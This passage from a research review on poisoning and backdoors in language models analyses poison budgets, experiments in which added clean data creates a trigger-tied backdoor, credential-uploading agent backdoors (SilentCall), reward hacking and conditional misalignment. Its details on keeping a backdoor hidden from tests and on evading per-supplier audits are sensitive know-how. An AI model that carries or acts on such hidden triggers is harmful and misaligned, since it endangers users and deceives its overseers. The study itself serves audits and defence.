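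The poisoned share of the training data is still the natural measure for general damage. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) compared the perplexity on clean text of poisoned and clean-trained models matched in size, amount of data and training schedule. Poisoning increased perplexity by a relative amount of roughly C·ε^a, where ε is the poisoned share and C and a depend on the model and the stage of training. As a dataset grows, a small fixed number of poisoned documents would therefore do less and less damage to the model's performance on ordinary text, while a backdoor planted by the same documents could remain at full strength. A larger poisoned share does not always make a backdoor more effective. In *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), the backdoor's success rate peaked at 58.7% with 30% of the data poisoned and was zero when all of it was.

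Hu and colleagues' results with smaller poisoning budgets give less support to the idea that the same number of poisoned documents is enough in every setting. With 250 poisoned documents, the success rate was 0.0% at every model size. This doesn't contradict Souly and colleagues, because Hu and colleagues tested a more complex behaviour, measured it after post-training, and used shorter documents. By the reported shares, their documents averaged about 200 tokens and Souly and colleagues' about 1,680, so 250 of the longer documents contain roughly as much text as 2,100 of the shorter ones. Anthropic notes that an attacker who can get one page into the training data could make it longer. Comparisons between studies should therefore include the number of poisoned tokens.

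With 50,000 poisoned documents and the rare string, the any-of-32 rate after post-training was 0.6% for the smallest model, 20.8% for the middle one and 0.8% for the largest, each trained on an amount of clean text suited to its size. The number of poisoned documents alone doesn't explain these rates, since the largest model was trained on as many as the middle one. The share of tokens that were poisoned doesn't explain them either. The middle model's rate was 20.8% with 0.025% of its tokens poisoned, but models of the same size averaged 4.0% in the main experiment, with 0.1% poisoned and about ten times as many documents. These smaller-budget results come from single runs, and results in the main experiment varied widely between seeds, so much of the pattern may be chance.

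The main experiment can't settle the question because every model was trained on the same number of poisoned documents in the same amount of text. Success rose with model size from 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. Souly and colleagues tested models of up to 13 billion parameters, and Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more complex behaviours.

The resistance point is still largely unknown for the most effective attack in these studies, the ordinary string in the 4-billion-parameter agent. Hu and colleagues tested it with 250 documents, which had no effect, and with about 500,000, which gave the 92.7%. The backdoor could begin to work almost anywhere between those two numbers.

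All these counts refer to documents that the model trained on. Much of the text an attacker posts online may never reach training, because web crawlers miss pages and developers filter what they collect. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for estimating how much gets through. If one in ten posted documents survived, an attacker who needed 250 in the training set would have to post 2,500.

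## When clean data strengthens the backdoor

A count of poisoned documents describes an attack well only if the rest of the training data makes little difference. Souly and colleagues noted that extra clean text could dilute the poison, but found that it had almost no effect. In either case, clean data wouldn't help the attacker. If P is the set of poisoned examples and C is a set of extra clean ones, the assumption is

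lift(S ∪ C ∪ P, τ) ≤ lift(S ∪ P, τ).

In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues describe exceptions to this rule. Training on their poison alone barely changed the model's behavior on triggered test inputs, but adding clean examples of the same kind created a working backdoor.

### Four experiments

The table shows how often each model gave the attacker's output on test inputs. The language-model results are for Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters.

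| Output | Poisoned examples | Clean examples added | Trigger, poison alone | Trigger, mixture | No trigger, mixture |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Digit read as 7 | 500 | 9,000 | 9.8% | 60.5% | at most 0.3% |
| Answer in German | 5,000 | 100,000 | 0% | 72.0% | 0% |
| 19th-century persona | 600 | 20,000 | 8.1% | 71.9% | at most 6.1% |
| Misaligned answer | 970 alone, 194 in the mixture | 776 | 6.7% | 15.7% | 4.5% |

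The researchers poisoned handwritten digits from 0 to 4 by adding a white patch in one corner and labelling them 7. Every training set also had 2,000 correctly labelled 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s, and they tested whether the patch worked on those four digits, which they had never poisoned. It rarely did until they added correctly labelled 0s to 4s without the patch. Because the number of training steps was fixed, this addition cut the number of times the network saw each poisoned image from 38 to about 8. When they instead added 9,000 more 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s, the patch worked on those four digits only 6.2% of the time.

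On its own, the poison also made the network classify 83.5% of unpatched 0s to 4s as 7, an error that any test on clean images would have revealed. The clean digits corrected this error and left the patch as the only explanation for the false labels.

In subliminal learning, a language model picks up a trait from another model's output even though the output doesn't mention the trait. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) gives the example of a "teacher" model told to be obsessed with cats while it continues sequences of numbers. A "student" model trained on those numbers sometimes expresses a fondness for cats too. *Phantom Transfer*, discussed earlier, used the same effect as an attack.

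Here the teacher was told to answer only in German, and it wrote lists of numbers for users who said their name was Michael. The clean examples were lists that the same model wrote for other users without the German instruction. No list contained any German, yet the student trained on the mixture answered ordinary questions in German when the user was Michael. Extra training steps don't explain the result. Training on the 5,000 poisoned lists alone for as many steps as the mixture still gave 0%, and training on 100,000 poisoned lists without clean ones gave at most 4%.

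In the bird-name experiment, the poisoned examples gave Michael obsolete bird names from an 1838 book when he asked for a species. The clean examples gave James and Alice names from the same book that are still current. On unrelated questions, the student then wrote like someone from the 19th century, but only for Michael. This experiment had no teacher model, so the effect doesn't depend on subliminal learning. The reported rates of 19th-century answers are probably too high, because an automated judge scored them. A human rater checked 220 responses that the judge had counted as 19th-century, all from a second model, and found a coherent persona in only 55.5%.

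A model is reward hacking when it exploits a flawed scoring rule instead of doing the task properly. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) propose a way to train on examples of reward hacking without teaching the model to do it. They add an instruction to each training prompt that asks for the bad behaviour, for instance code that passes the given test and fails on most other inputs. When the model is later used without the instruction, it hacks less than one trained without it.

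In the dilution experiment, the inoculation prompt became the trigger. This prompt described passing the grading script as the model's only goal. The clean examples were the untrained model's answers to similar tasks under an ordinary assistant prompt. After training on the mixture, the model sometimes gave harmful answers to unrelated questions under the inoculation prompt. For example, it advised a user to wait after a child may have swallowed a button battery.

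This effect is much smaller than the other three. A model trained only on clean examples scored 5.4% by the same measure, so the mixture raised the score by about 10 points. All the runs used 970 examples and the same number of steps, so neither dataset size nor training length can explain the difference.

### A model with two features

The researchers explain the effect with ridge regression, a linear model that penalises large weights. In the German experiment, a training example can have two features: the task (continuing a list of numbers) and the trigger (the name Michael). Poisoned examples have both, while clean ones have only the task.

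Let T be the share of the trait that the student attributes to the task, and G the share it attributes to the trigger. The full trait counts as 1, so the student predicts T + G on a poisoned example, where the right value is 1. On a clean example of the same kind it predicts T, and the right value is 0. With n_p poisoned and n_c clean examples, training minimises

n_p·(1 − T − G)² + q·n_c·T² + a·T² + c·G².

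Here q measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 for unrelated data to 1 for the same prompts without the trigger. The last two terms are the penalty. The researchers assume c is much larger than a, because the task fills the whole prompt and the name is a small part of it. A weak feature needs a larger weight to change the output by the same amount, so using it incurs a larger penalty.

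At the minimum, moving a little of the trait from the task to the trigger must neither raise nor lower the total. The first term depends only on T + G, so it drops out, leaving

(a + q·n_c)·T = c·G.

For illustration, the researchers use a = 50 and c = 1,500. Without clean data, T is then 30 times as large as G, and the student attributes almost everything to the task. Each closely matched clean example (q = 1) makes the task a more expensive explanation, because it shows the task without the trait. With 1,450 of them, T and G are equal. Solving for G gives

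G = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c)).

The table applies this to 5,000 poisoned examples with q = 1. Its last three columns give the predicted strength of the trait on three kinds of test prompt.

| Clean examples | Task and trigger (T + G) | Task only (T) | Trigger only (G) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 99% | 96% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 89% | 52% | 37% |
| 5,000 | 81% | 19% | 63% |
| 100,000 | 77% | 1% | 76% |

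The effect of clean data therefore depends on which prompts are tested. On prompts with both the task and the trigger, clean data slightly weakens the trait, as the usual assumption predicts. On task prompts without the trigger, it almost removes the trait, and on other prompts with the trigger, it creates a backdoor. The German experiment tested only conversational questions, which contain the name but not the number task. The digit experiment tested all three cases and found the same pattern, with the shape of the digits 0 to 4 serving as the task.

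Clean-label attacks on images also have to weaken a competing explanation. *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* did this by altering the poisoned images, while in the dilution experiments the clean examples do it.

### Testing the explanation

The formula implies that clean data can't compensate for too little poison. However large n_c becomes, G stays below 1/(1 + c/n_p), which is 77% for 5,000 poisoned examples and 25% for 500. In the experiment with 100,000 clean lists, the German rate was 72% with 5,000 poisoned lists, 18% with 500 and zero with 400.

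Clean data should also strengthen the backdoor less when it resembles the poison less. Replacing all the clean number lists with general instructions and answers reduced the German rate to zero. In the reward-hacking experiment, the rate of misaligned answers fell from 15.7% to 9.7% when the clean data was general instructions and to 6.0% when it was maths problems. Removing the names from every example eliminated the German backdoor in all nine settings tested.

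Measurements of two students' activations partly support the explanation. The researchers compared how far a name moved each student's activations towards German with how far an instruction to answer in German moved the original model's. In the student trained on the mixture, the name Michael moved them about 80% as far as the instruction did, and other names about 4%. In the student trained only on poison, the figures were about 14% and 7%. That student had learned a tendency towards German too weak to affect its answers.

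The model predicts less accurately where the effect peaks. If the training set has a fixed size, G should be largest when the poisoned share is √q/(1 + √q), which is 50% for closely matched clean data. The German rate peaked at a poisoned share of 30% in one set of runs and 35% in another. For bird names, the effect in one trained model peaked at a share of about 8%, which would require a q below 0.01 even though the clean examples were also requests for bird names.

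Some results contradict the model. It predicts that poison alone never creates the backdoor, but Gemma-3-4b-it, a smaller open language model, learned to answer Michael in German from about 50,000 poisoned lists without any clean ones. It also predicts that more data of both kinds strengthens the effect, but in a version of the experiment with a misaligned teacher, the rate of misaligned answers was 70% with 4,743 poisoned and 95,257 clean examples, and only 26% with 150,000 of each.

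The regression also leaves out training batches, whose size affects whether the model learns the backdoor. With 500 poisoned and 100,000 clean lists, none of the nine runs with batches of 16, 32 or 64 learned it, while batches of 256 gave German rates of up to 24%. The backdoor seems to need about one poisoned example per batch. That would explain why, with batches of 128, raising the number of clean lists from 25,000 to 200,000 lowered the German rate from 10% and 24% in two runs to 0% and 2%. These results fit poorly with the idea that small batches keep clean data from diluting the poison.

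The result also depends on the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. Gemma answered in German at rates of 88–98% with AdamW, which adjusts the step size for each weight, but never did so with plain gradient descent. Most of the experiments trained only a LoRA adapter, a small set of added weights. Training all the weights also produced the backdoor, but it later vanished in six of nine runs.

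The evidence comes from two small language models and a digit classifier, all trained on data that the researchers built for the purpose. They didn't test pretraining or larger models. Most of the experiments used the name Michael as the trigger, and the researchers didn't check whether similar names also set off the backdoor. The effect didn't appear with a dataset of risky financial advice, which made a model misaligned without any clean data. Adding clean data only limited the misalignment to prompts with the trigger.

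### Keeping the behaviour tied to its trigger

Clean data can help an attacker hide a backdoor even when the poison works without it. If a model misbehaves on every input, its owner will soon notice. *SilentCall* measured how often its agents uploaded the user's credentials on requests without the trigger date. The table covers the 63 runs that installed the backdoor, grouped by the number of clean examples. A run counts as "tied to the trigger" if the agent issued the upload command on at most 2% of these requests.

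| Clean examples | Runs with the backdoor | Tied to the trigger | Median rate on ordinary requests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 795 | 11 | 0 | 94% |
| 1,193 | 10 | 1 | 86% |
| 1,591 | 7 | 3 | 13% |
| 1,988 | 7 | 6 | 0.5% |
| 2,386 | 5 | 5 | 0.5% |
| 3,181 | 23 | 23 | 0.3% |

*SilentCall* concludes that the backdoor stays hidden as long as the poisoned examples don't outnumber the clean ones. The command stayed tied to its trigger in 31 of the 36 runs that met this condition and in 7 of the 27 that didn't. But the number of clean examples alone separates the runs better. The command stayed tied to its trigger in 34 of the 35 runs with at least 1,988 clean examples and in 4 of the 28 with fewer. That cut-off comes from these same results, so it needs testing on new runs. The runs with more clean data also trained for more steps.

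Attack success rates were at least 90% in all these runs, so that measure alone can't distinguish a hidden backdoor from an agent that uploads credentials on nearly every request. In the regression table, clean data likewise has little effect on prompts with both features but sharply reduces the behaviour on task prompts without the trigger.

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found that ordinary safety tests can miss misalignment that remains when harmless data is mixed into training. They trained GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and harmless chat. Training on the insecure code alone makes the model give harmful answers to unrelated questions. With up to 90% insecure code in the mixture, fewer than 0.4% of answers to standard test questions were misaligned. When the prompt asked for the answer in a code template, the rate was 22.3% with 20% insecure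 code and 25.0% with 90%. Nobody had chosen the template as a trigger during training, but it worked as one because it resembled the insecure examples.

### Consequences for definitions

Resistance is a property of a training algorithm together with a clean set. In the German experiment, the algorithm and the 5,000 poisoned lists stayed the same while the lift went from zero to 72 points. A claim about an algorithm in general therefore has to cover a class of clean sets as well as the possible poison:

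The definition requires that Pr[ lift(S ∪ P, τ) > ε ] ≤ δ for every clean dataset S in the class, every set of poisoned examples P within the budget and every trigger τ in T. The bound must therefore hold even for clean datasets in the class that strengthen the backdoor.

An experiment on one dataset tests this for a single S.

An owner also can't show that a suspicious subset is safe by training on it by itself. Suppose one supplier provides the 5,000 lists for Michael and another provides the 100,000 clean ones. A model trained on either set alone never answers in German, so each would pass a separate test, but a model trained on both has the backdoor. A reliable test has to use the combined data, and the owner has to repeat it when new data arrives.

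This matters more for audits than for estimates of how much poison an attacker needs. Large training sets usually already contain many ordinary examples that resemble the poison and provide the contrast. The refusals in Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning data also provided it, so their poison counts apply when contrasting data is present, and the dilution results don't contradict them.

Poisoning curves can fall as well as rise. In the German experiment with 30,000 examples, the success rate was zero at both ends of the curve, so the midpoint rule used in the Mithridates audit would put the resistance point at a success rate of zero. Half the peak rate, about 29%, doesn't identify a single point either, because the curve crosses it twice. The owner could instead report the highest success rate and the smallest poisoned share at which the success rate exceeds the tolerance. Varying the numbers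 of poisoned and clean examples separately would be better still, because changing the poisoned share of a fixed-size dataset changes both.

A certificate covers only training sets within a stated distance of the one the owner used to compute it. If it allows ten insertions, it covers any ten added examples, clean or poisoned, but an owner who adds 100,000 clean ones has to compute a new certificate. Differential privacy avoids this problem because its bound holds for every clean set, but with 5,000 poisoned examples the bound is far too loose to help.
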